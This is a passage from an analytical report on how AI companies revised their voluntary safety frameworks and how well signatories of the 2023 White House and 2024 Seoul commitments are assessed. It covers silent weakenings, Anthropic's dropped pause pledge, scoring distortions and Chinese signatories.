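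For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. There are three possible answers, and each of them occurs in the frameworks:

- Meta's changelog told readers that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This change was announced.
- Microsoft moved from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every 12 months, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". A reader would learn that something had changed but not that the discussions would be less frequent, so this change was partially announced.
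- OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access for testing its models. In the next version, only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the difference. This change was silent.

Companies published an account for eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 out altogether. Counting the partial announcements as failures, 64% of the changes were not properly identified:

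(118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

The lenient figure, which includes partial announcements, is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. The choice between the lenient and strict figures matters a lot. The lenient one is enough for someone who wants to know roughly what a revision was about, but an auditor who needs to know whether a company still owes a particular test should use the strict one.

Anthropic's account of its largest revision, in February 2026, runs to more than 14,000 words but does not identify 58 of the 86 material changes by the strict standard. For several of its other revisions, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit. The one Zhu traced showed all five material changes, while the two prose summaries published with it missed two of them by the strict standard.

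Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to give reasons for material changes to their frameworks. A company can give those reasons without listing what it changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the requirement took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but there is no sign yet that it has helped.

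### Are the frameworks getting weaker?

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs of versions. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

This figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting them as changes lowers the weakened share to about 48%. The evidence supports the claim that companies usually loosen a promise when they change it, but not that every revised framework is weaker as a whole. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. Google DeepMind also strengthened more commitments than it weakened when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1. The count also gives important and trivial promises equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as halving the frequency of an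 internal meeting.

By the strict standard, companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one, failing to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. This suggests that companies seldom hide the subject of an unwelcome change but are often vague about its direction. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and people who write changelogs may simply be more eager to describe changes they are proud of.

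No human coded the entries independently of Zhu, which is a serious limit. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made a first pass under written rules, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Three repeat runs by Claude led Zhu to re-examine 249 disputed entries, and Claude coded those again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Anthropic's frameworks are part of the study, so it would have been better to include a model from another company or a second person.

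The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it. There, the two additional models' agreement with Zhu's codes was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the 0.667 that the scale's inventor requires for even tentative conclusions. In the re-examination, Zhu also reclassified many silent changes as partially announced, which lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The 64% and 75% figures are therefore more dependable than the 30%.

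### What happened to the promise to stop?

The fourth Seoul commitment, to stop if safeguards cannot keep a model's risks below the company's thresholds, is the most important one to follow through these revisions. The UK government featured it in its announcement of the commitments. Even in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025, most companies wrote about pausing in phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and usually left the final decision to their executives.

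Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into levels, with stricter ones for more capable models.

In October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, Anthropic softened its promise to pause. If a model needed the stricter safeguards and they weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for example by using temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. In the May 2025 version of the policy, however, Anthropic still promised to pause training a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place.

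Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

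In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it will delay development or release as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It promised to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever competitors do. It turned many of the stronger safeguards it had planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry.

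In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress on them. It described those goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

### Why did Anthropic change its mind?

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models had learned enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

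Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. Finally, it concluded that no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

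These reasons rest on Anthropic's belief, as reported by Williams and Freund, that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

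### What do the critics say?

Williams and Freund's first reaction to Anthropic's decision was rather negative. They argued that a promise to pause makes it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a dramatic warning to governments. In their view, a report in which a company admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead anyway would not have the same effect. They also worried that other developers would use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

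They came to view the new policy more favourably, particularly because they valued the published safety goals and the risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. They worried less than others about the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. They also thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it wouldn't follow. But they noted that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that independent review of a report is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They added that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

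The case for candour is good, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic is keeping its Seoul promise. The text the UK and Republic of Korea governments published makes no exception for what competitors do. If a company judged the risk too high but went ahead because its rivals had, that would be hard to reconcile with the text.

The Seoul commitments also partly addressed the problem of competition. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI made the same promise as Anthropic, so if all of them kept it, none would fall behind the others by stopping. They could still fall behind a developer that never signed, such as DeepSeek. They would also have to trust one another, which is difficult when nobody checks whether they are keeping the promise.

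Other signatories have moved in the same direction:

- Google DeepMind added a provision in version 3.0 of its framework that lets it consider how little a model adds to the risk from competitors' models when it decides whether to deploy.
- OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, and said so in its changelog.
- xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model may give dishonest answers in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk. It published no account of the change.

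When companies' safety rules depend on what competitors do, one company lowering its safeguards can give the next grounds to lower its own. However, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has said that a company with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if less careful competitors go ahead.

Meta's change is easier to defend. Meta used to rule out releasing a high-risk model, and now it will release one if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new rule is weaker, but it is roughly what companies agreed to at Seoul, where they promised to stop only if safeguards would not be enough.

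Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported a harsher assessment by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers in July 2026. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their finding that the commitments became weaker is still consistent with the texts Zhu compared, although Meta weakened its commitments less than Anthropic did.

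The institute also advised Anthropic to reverse changes it made in version 3.0. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times without restoring the old structure. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company has this freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still begins with recommendations for the industry and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

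## Do the same promises ask the same of every signatory?

A promise to hold back a dangerous model could force OpenAI to give up a major product launch, but it has little effect on Samsung Electronics as long as Samsung's models stay well behind the best ones. All 16 White House signatories promised to protect their model weights, although Palantir mainly sells software that runs on other companies' models and may have few weights of its own. An assessor who scores every signatory on every promise has to decide how to score promises that don't apply to a company, and this decision can change the company's score by almost ten percentage points.

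### Four roles among the signatories

The signatories of the two sets of commitments fall roughly into four roles. The table gives examples of each.

| Role | White House signatories | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Trains general-purpose models at or near the frontier | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| Trains smaller or specialised models | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Stability AI | Cohere, Magic, Naver |
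| Makes chips | Nvidia | Nvidia, Samsung Electronics |
| Mainly works with other companies' models | Palantir, Scale AI | 01.AI, which turned to building on DeepSeek's models in 2025 |

Many companies have more than one role. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips but also trains the Nemotron language models. Microsoft trains small models such as Phi-4 and sells access to much larger ones from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues chose Phi-4 as Microsoft's flagship but gave the company a watermarking point for a tool that checks images from OpenAI's DALL-E on Microsoft's cloud.

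A company's role also affects which safety work earns it credit. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to other developers, had red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI but got no credit for it. Wang and colleagues counted only tests of a company's own models, and they found no sign that Scale AI's staff had red-teamed Donovan, its system for military planners. Large developers can gain from their role. Six of them earned two of the 30 points through the Frontier Model Forum, which a company like Palantir probably couldn't have joined.

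The White House seems to have noticed the problem as the list grew. Its second-round text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), includes a sentence recognising that AI actors have "different responsibilities depending on their roles". Its July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has no such sentence. But nobody specified which responsibilities went with which role, and all the companies accepted the same eight promises.

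### What does a signatory without a frontier model owe?

The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, so a company whose models don't match the best could argue that it doesn't have to assess risks or set thresholds. It is less clear whether such a company must publish a safety framework. In the text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, every signatory undertakes to publish one, but the purpose is to show how it develops its frontier models responsibly, and a company without any could argue that it has nothing to show.

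That reply would defeat much of the point of the promise. Companies agreed to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, which requires setting the threshold before a model reaches it. A company that waits until its first frontier model is ready will write its rules under pressure to launch. It seems reasonable to expect at least a short framework from every signatory that explains how it would recognise a frontier model of its own and what it would do then. Magic published something like this. METR quotes Magic's commitment to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before "deploying frontier coding models".

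METR's comparison suggests that a company's role may explain some gaps in its framework but doesn't justify them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, whose frameworks have no capability thresholds, are not leading developers of general-purpose models. But neither are G42 and Magic, and both described capabilities that would require stronger safeguards.

Whether a signatory has a frontier model depends on how far a model can be behind the best one and still count as frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind. It also cites the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which requires a model to outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

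Suppose a signatory releases a model that only matches one the leading developer released eight months ago, and the leader has since moved well ahead. Both of these definitions would normally count the new model as frontier AI, but the Seoul definition, read literally, would not. That reading could at times leave only two or three of the 20 signatories with any duties, which is surely not what the governments wanted.

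A cut-off in months also has faults. Brundage and colleagues warn that it would cover very few systems if progress slowed. They add that a model can score poorly on general tests and still have dangerous abilities in one field.

The Seoul definition also leaves out such specialised models. In 2023, researchers at CNAS noted that scientists had used a drug-discovery AI tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. The Seoul commitments would not apply to a tool like that. G42's framework nevertheless covers biological design tools, which is more than the company promised. Tim Fist of CNAS thought so many developers could build narrow systems that getting commitments from all of them would be nearly impossible.

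However, the definition covers systems as well as models, so it may include companies that don't train models. If a company connects another developer's frontier model to its customers' data and lets the model act on their computers, the result could be a highly capable general-purpose system. The company might then have to assess the risks in that setting, even though it has no model weights to protect.

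### Two yardsticks in the White House commitments

The July 2023 scope clause covers models that beat the best in the industry, while the September clause covers models that beat the company's own best. It isn't clear whether the September wording replaced the July wording for the first seven signatories. If it didn't, Inflection had promised to red-team only models that beat GPT-4 and its peers, while Adobe had promised to do so every time it improved on its best image model. Adobe, which makes design software, would then have had heavier duties than Inflection, a start-up trying to compete with OpenAI. Wang and colleagues gave both companies zero out of three for red-teaming, but only Adobe's score clearly concerns work that the company had promised.

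The September clause also works badly for a company that has never produced a model. Its first model would have no earlier model to outperform, so the clause might cover it automatically or not at all.

Both clauses restrict only the promises that mention particular models. Every signatory, whatever it makes, promised to join a forum on safety standards, advance safety research, protect children and support training for students and workers. An assessor can fairly mark Palantir down for documenting no safety research, because the promise to advance it doesn't depend on training a model.

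### Credit for watermarks that a company doesn't need

The White House signatories average 92.2% on watermarking, far more than on any other promise. But half of the 16 companies make no audio or image models, at least among their flagships, so they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues gave each of these eight companies all four points by default, which accounts for 32 of the 256 points the group received across all promises.

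The study reports an average of 83.9% for the eight companies that do make such models, although the scores in its table average 84.4%. Six of them have full marks, Stability AI has three points out of four, and Apple has none. Watermarking is still the best-kept promise, so the default points raise its score but don't change its rank. They distort comparisons between companies more seriously.

Cohere, whose flagship models produce only text, met 13 of the 30 indicators, or 43%. Four of the 13 are for watermarking. Without those four, its score would be 9 of 26, or 35%.

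| Company | Score in the study | Score without non-applicable watermarking items |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| Google | 23 of 30 (76.7%) | No change |
| Cohere | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 9 of 26 (34.6%) |
| Adobe | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | No change |
| Inflection | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 7 of 26 (26.9%) |

Cohere falls below Adobe, which it had outscored only because it received points for something it doesn't do. Anthropic's lead over Google shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to about a quarter of a point. The mean for all 16 companies drops from 53.3% to 49.5%.

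The default points are defensible if the score is meant to show whether a company broke its promise. Anthropic doesn't make images, so it broke no promise by not watermarking them, and giving it zeros would be worse than giving it the default points. But most readers will probably take 43% to be the share of the promised work that Cohere can document, and the four default points make the score misleading when read that way.

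Deciding which items apply to a company is difficult, partly because the study scored model-specific items on each company's flagship. Amazon received the point for watermarking audio because its flagship, Nova, produced none. Stability AI did not receive that point, even though its flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, makes only images. The company's separate audio model may explain the zero. Meta's and Microsoft's flagships produce only text, but both companies earned their points with other products. If the study had scored only flagships, they would also have received the points by default.

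### How one company moves an average by six points

Wang and colleagues also gave Palantir default points for protecting model weights, explaining in their tables that, as far as they know, it does not develop frontier models. In their text they still count it among the companies that scored zero, which is why the study has two averages for this promise, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results.

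Three indicators across 16 companies give 48 possible points. The companies other than Palantir earned eight of them, so the total is eight if Palantir gets zero and 11 if it gets full marks.

Wang and colleagues' 2025 conference version has the same two averages and still lists Palantir among the zeros. It leaves out the tables, so someone reading only that version can see that the figures disagree but not why. Palantir's overall score also differs between the text (36.7%) and the longer version's table (47%). Without the watermarking and weight-security items, the score would be 7 of 23, or 30%.

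The researchers scored both Scale AI and Palantir on a system rather than a model, but for weight security they gave Scale AI zero and Palantir three points. They don't explain the difference, though Scale AI might train some models of its own, which could justify it. The average depends heavily on how an assessor treats these two companies.

| Treatment | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies get zero | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |
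| Palantir gets full marks, Scale AI gets zero | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| Both get full marks | 14 of 48 | 29.2% |
| Leave out Palantir | 8 of 45 | 17.8% |
| Leave out both | 8 of 42 | 19.0% |

It is probably best to leave out Palantir, and Scale AI too if it trains no models, which gives an average of 18% or 19%. The main finding, that weight security has the lowest average of the eight promises, holds however the two companies are treated. Even 29.2% would be below the next lowest average, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

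### How could assessors and governments allow for roles?

The easiest remedy is to drop the items that don't apply to a company, because Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score and anyone can recalculate the totals. However, companies would then no longer be scored on the same items, and one indicator would be worth 3.8% of Cohere's score but 3.3% of Adobe's. Someone would also have to decide which items apply, and a company with a small model and weak security would benefit from presenting itself as only a user of other companies' models.

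An assessor could also compare each company only with others in the same role. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum average 74.4% on the White House commitments, and the other ten signatories average 40.7%. Without the watermarking items that don't apply, the averages are 73.9% and 34.8%, so the default points had made the gap look smaller. But the gap may reflect the companies' businesses as much as their efforts. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, or Adobe with Stability AI, is a better way to judge effort.

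However, some of the groups would be tiny. Nvidia is the only company on the White House list that is mainly a chip maker, so its group would have no other company to compare it with. The assessor would also have to sort the companies by judgement, which would bring back some of the discretion that starting from a list of signatories was meant to remove.

Governments could avoid much of this by writing separate promises for each role, as Wang and colleagues recommend. They cite as an example to follow a set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House (2024) announced in September 2024. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages many developers use as training data, promised only to source its data responsibly and safeguard it from abusive images. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made the same promise. They also promised to stress-test their models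 to keep them from producing such images, and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

The announcement lists different measures for other kinds of business. The payment services Cash App and Square were curbing payments to companies that produce or publish the abuse, and Snap promised to improve its reporting process. Microsoft is listed again as the owner of a search engine and of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An assessor could score Common Crawl on its single promise without having to make up a rule for all the others.

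But tailored commitments also let companies choose the roles in which they make promises. Google and Meta both train models that generate images, yet neither made the three promises for model developers. The White House listed only what they were doing on their own platforms, much of which was existing work. They may have made similar promises elsewhere, since many companies had signed a separate set of principles from the child-protection group Thorn. Still, the omission is easy to miss in an announcement that mentions both companies favourably. Another problem is that each company decides for itself when the qualifier about a model's purpose applies.

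### The case for one text

A single text for all companies is short, quick to negotiate and easy for the public to understand. It also spares governments from sorting companies into roles that may soon be out of date. If officials had written separate promises in 2023, they might have classed Nvidia as a chip maker and left red-teaming and public reports on models out of its promises. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had its own large language model. Wang and colleagues gave it 67% for red-teaming and 86% for public reporting, where OpenAI and Microsoft each got 71%.

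A uniform text can also bind a company before it reaches the frontier, when it gives up little by promising to stop at a threshold. It would be much harder to get that promise from a company about to release the world's best model. Wang and colleagues accept that promises which don't yet apply could be useful later, but they remain sceptical of giving every company the same ones. Their scepticism seems right when it comes to scoring companies, but less convincing as an objection to having them all sign the same text. A company can reasonably sign a promise that it may need in three years, as long as nobody gives it credit for keeping that promise now.

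Governments could get most of both benefits by attaching a condition to each promise. Every company would sign the same text, but only those that release an image generator would have to watermark its output, and only those that hold unreleased model weights would have to secure them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already works somewhat like this, since its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models.

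The Seoul text's definition of frontier AI also sets a condition, but nobody is responsible for deciding which of the 20 signatories meet it. Governments could ask each company to declare once a year which promises apply to it and why, so that outsiders could challenge a self-serving answer. This would be little extra work for some companies. Anthropic, for example, already has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each.

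## Can signatories be ranked together despite differences in timing, country and openness?

Ranking all the signatories together can separate the best-documented companies from the worst-documented, but it can't show how much of the difference in their scores comes from safety work. The companies signed at different times, answer to different governments and publish different amounts about themselves. Timing matters less than it first appears, and differences between countries affect only some comparisons. Openness is the hardest to correct for because it affects almost every score.

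### Does signing early lead to a higher score?

In the assessment by Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13.3%. Companies seem to score higher the more time they have had since signing.

But the July group had less than two months longer than the September group, and both had over 15 months before scoring closed. The researchers therefore doubt that time explains the gap, and suggest that the July companies' "business practices better align with the commitments".

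A rough calculation suggests that differences in timing explain less than a third of the 24-point gap. If every company had started from zero on the day it signed and then earned points at a steady rate, the July group would have gained about four percentage points a month, making its head start worth about seven points. This is probably an overestimate, because some companies were already doing part of the work before they signed.

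Time matters more for Apple, which had only about five months. At the September group's rate, a company would reach about 14% in that time, almost exactly Apple's score. Apple might not have caught up even with more time, since it signed only after launching Apple Intelligence and was newer to generative AI than most of the other companies. But its last place is weak evidence that it takes its promises less seriously than the others do.

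It is harder to test whether business fit explains the rest. Six of the seven July signatories scored at least 66.7%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, the same as Scale AI and Stability AI, which signed in September. Inflection had as much time as OpenAI and was trying to compete with it, so neither time nor type of business accounts for its low score.

Inflection was a start-up, so it may have lacked the staff to do the work or to write it up. But being large wasn't enough to score well, since IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Apple all scored 53.3% or less. The six companies that did well had both a big stake in general-purpose models and plenty of money. Business fit is probably part of the explanation, but only one company provides evidence that it isn't the whole explanation.

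### Does joining the Frontier Model Forum help?

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than any of the other ten White House signatories, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the others. This is largely the same finding as the one about signing dates, because the two comparisons involve nearly the same groups.

| Signed | Forum members | Companies | Time before scoring closed | Average score |
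|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Yes | 6 | 17 months | 74.4% |
| July 2023 | No (Inflection) | 1 | 17 months | 36.7% |
| September 2023 | No | 8 | 15 months | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | No (Apple) | 1 | 5 months | 13.3% |

The forum's members are the July signatories except Inflection. No late signatory in the sample belonged to the forum, so these scores can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of signing early.

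Some of the gap comes from two information-sharing points that members earned largely through the forum. Only three non-members earned one of these points, and only one earned the other. Without these two points, members average 72.6% and non-members 42.1%, so the gap narrows from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

The remaining gap doesn't show that joining the forum makes a company behave better. Companies that already had strong safety teams had the most reason to found the forum, and would probably have scored well without it. Similarly, the White House may have started with the companies it expected to do best.

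Still, the forum could plausibly help. Wang and colleagues note that it publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after making their commitments. Scoring them before they joined and again a year later, and comparing their progress with that of similar companies that stayed out, could have tested whether membership helps. But the study scored each company only once. The four founding members average 78.3%, while Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%, but the founders may have been ahead from the start.

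An assessor could correct for timing by scoring every company the same number of months after it signed. To give Apple the 15 months that the September group had, the assessor would have to wait until October 2025. That would remove the September group's advantage of extra time, but it would also give Apple longer to learn from what other companies had published. It is simpler to print the signing date beside each score and leave very late signatories out of the ranking.

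### Why have the Chinese signatories published no frameworks?

None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, has published the safety framework it promised. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that the problem is not specific to China, and five of the other 17 signatories have not published one either. If the eight companies without a framework had been picked at random from the 20 signatories, the chance that they would include all three Chinese companies would be about 5%. Nationality may therefore matter, but three companies are too few to be confident.

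The companies' own reasons are unclear. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2026, the company chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". In reply to another question, it said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI safe and controllable, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and "there are still many uncertainties". Z.ai might give the same reasons for not publishing a framework, but that question wasn't about the framework.

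Joining late does little to excuse the other two, since Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day in February 2025 and both had a published framework by March. 01.AI has a better excuse because it turned to building on another company's models and may have no frontier model of its own.

A more general explanation is that Chinese companies look to their government for direction. The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments allows for this, since each company is to consider its home government's views on thresholds where appropriate. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because regulators expect different things of them. Draft rules and policy guidance can change these companies' behavior long before any law takes effect.

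A company in that position might see little benefit in publishing a document its own regulator hasn't asked for, but most American signatories published a framework although no American law required one in early 2025 either.

### What Chinese law requires instead

Zhang and colleagues explain that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment before releasing a model. To pass, the company has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

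A Chinese national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, covers 31 categories of risk. The company must keep records showing that its training data and labelling follow the rules and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the model in use. The model must then pass tests for the 31 risks. The standard is officially a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge whether companies comply with the binding rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, penalties under Chinese law include suspension of the service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

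Zhipu therefore faces checks before release that no signatory faced under the Seoul commitments alone. But these checks mostly concern different dangers from those covered by the frameworks promised at Seoul. Such a framework would specify how capable a model must be at, say, designing a biological weapon before the company adds safeguards or stops. The Chinese rules don't require one, but Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make companies submit one and pass tests for dangerous capabilities when they register a model. They note that a February 2024 draft of the security requirements had mentioned self-replicating AI, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

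In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the similarity between China's AI Safety Commitments and the Seoul text could lead to more agreement on good practice. A few weeks later, the number of Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments rose from one to three, but no frameworks followed. A July 2025 version of the Chinese commitments asks companies to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and Zhang and colleagues report that five more companies signed it.

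### Should an assessment make allowances for a company's country?

The Future of Life Institute gives its graders a summary of Chinese regulation before they assess any company. The summary explains how much force each kind of rule has in practice, from national laws to draft standards and policy guidance. Each of the six parts of the assessment also includes a note on the relevant Chinese rules. The institute does this because some graders may not know Chinese law, and might otherwise expect every company to explain itself in public documents, as many American and European companies do.

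The institute acknowledges that the comparison is difficult. Voluntary company promises are common in the United States, while draft laws that are not yet in force are common in China, and the institute says it isn't obvious which a company is more likely to follow. Its graders also see the relevant parts of the EU code and American state laws, so they consider the legal duties of other companies as well as Chinese ones.

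The summary doesn't specify how much credit graders should give. They gave Z.ai a D- and DeepSeek an F on safety frameworks, although neither company has published one and both operate under the same national laws. Some reviewers gave Z.ai credit for having a dedicated safety team. The correction therefore depends on each grader's judgement, and outsiders can't work out what grade a company would have received without it.

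Whether to make such a correction depends on what the assessment is for. An assessment of how safely a company operates should count work that the law requires, because compulsory tests can find dangerous flaws just as well as voluntary tests can. It would be odd to credit a Californian company for a framework that state law now requires while ignoring a Chinese company's compulsory security assessment.

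But if an assessment is meant to show whether companies kept the promise they made at Seoul, it should make no allowance for where they are based. Zhipu and Mistral AI agreed to the same text, and neither published a framework. Chinese rules may help explain Zhipu's failure, but Zhipu still did not keep its promise.

### When silence looks like inaction

Assessors who use public documents can't easily tell whether a company has done no safety work or has done some without publishing it. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or help with cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it has not published the results. An assessor who found no other evidence would score DeepSeek the same as a company that ran no tests. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese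 developers had published results from risk evaluations.

The problem affects most of the White House scores, because on the 23 indicators outside the public-reporting commitment, a company can lose a point for not publicising work it never promised to publicise. Wang and colleagues add that companies often take old documents down or put important ones several layers deep on their websites. A company's score may therefore depend partly on how well it organises its website.

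They defend the method on the grounds that the commitments are prominent and public, and that the companies say they support transparency. The method also treats companies equally in one respect, because each controls what it publishes. That is a good reason to criticise a company for publishing too little, but it doesn't justify concluding that the company has done too little to meet its commitments.

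Secrecy is most justified when it concerns how companies protect model weights, because details could help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute does not assess spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it, but Wang and colleagues did score weight security.

An assessment that leaves out the security of model weights omits one of the most important promises, but one that includes it may penalise companies for sensible caution. Companies can, however, disclose something about their security without revealing much sensitive detail. Anthropic disclosed that it has a programme for detecting insider threats, a fact that seems unlikely to help an attacker, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with access controls. Each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they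 do.

### Does it help to read only one kind of document?

SaferAI scored only safety frameworks, partly to reduce the advantage of companies that publish a lot. Another reason, Stelling and colleagues point out, is that a research paper may describe something a company did only once. Anthropic, for example, wrote about open-ended red-teaming in 2022. If its framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it.

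Reading only frameworks can't reveal unpublished work, though. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, but some of the seven are very large businesses that may well have internal auditors and not mention them in a document about AI. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong practices and a thin framework could score below one with weaker practices and a fuller framework.

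They reply that companies should document these practices publicly, because a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold them to account. This is convincing if readers take the result as a ranking of the companies' frameworks and not of their safety.

### Can surveys fill the gaps?

An assessor can also ask companies directly. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies in its index. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI did not.

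The survey produced information that would otherwise be hard to find. Z.ai reported that within the past year it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide and return to an earlier version within 12 hours. It also reported a written policy of telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said that it has no such written policy. Published frameworks alone would probably have suggested the opposite, since OpenAI has one and Z.ai doesn't.

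However, the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. Z.ai's policy is also hard to judge without knowing where it sets the limit.

Surveys can also penalise candour. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff were using the model widely. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. The advice seems sound, but a company that ignored the survey could have finished outside testing just as late and avoided the criticism.

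Companies' answers can also change how the Future of Life Institute describes their record on the Seoul commitments. The table compares the descriptions in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) with those in its 2026 index.

| Company | Framework status, November 2025 | Framework status, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented | Yes |
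| OpenAI | In progress | In progress | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Not clear | In progress | Yes |
| Meta | Not clear | Substantially implemented | Yes |
| xAI | Substantially implemented | In progress | No |

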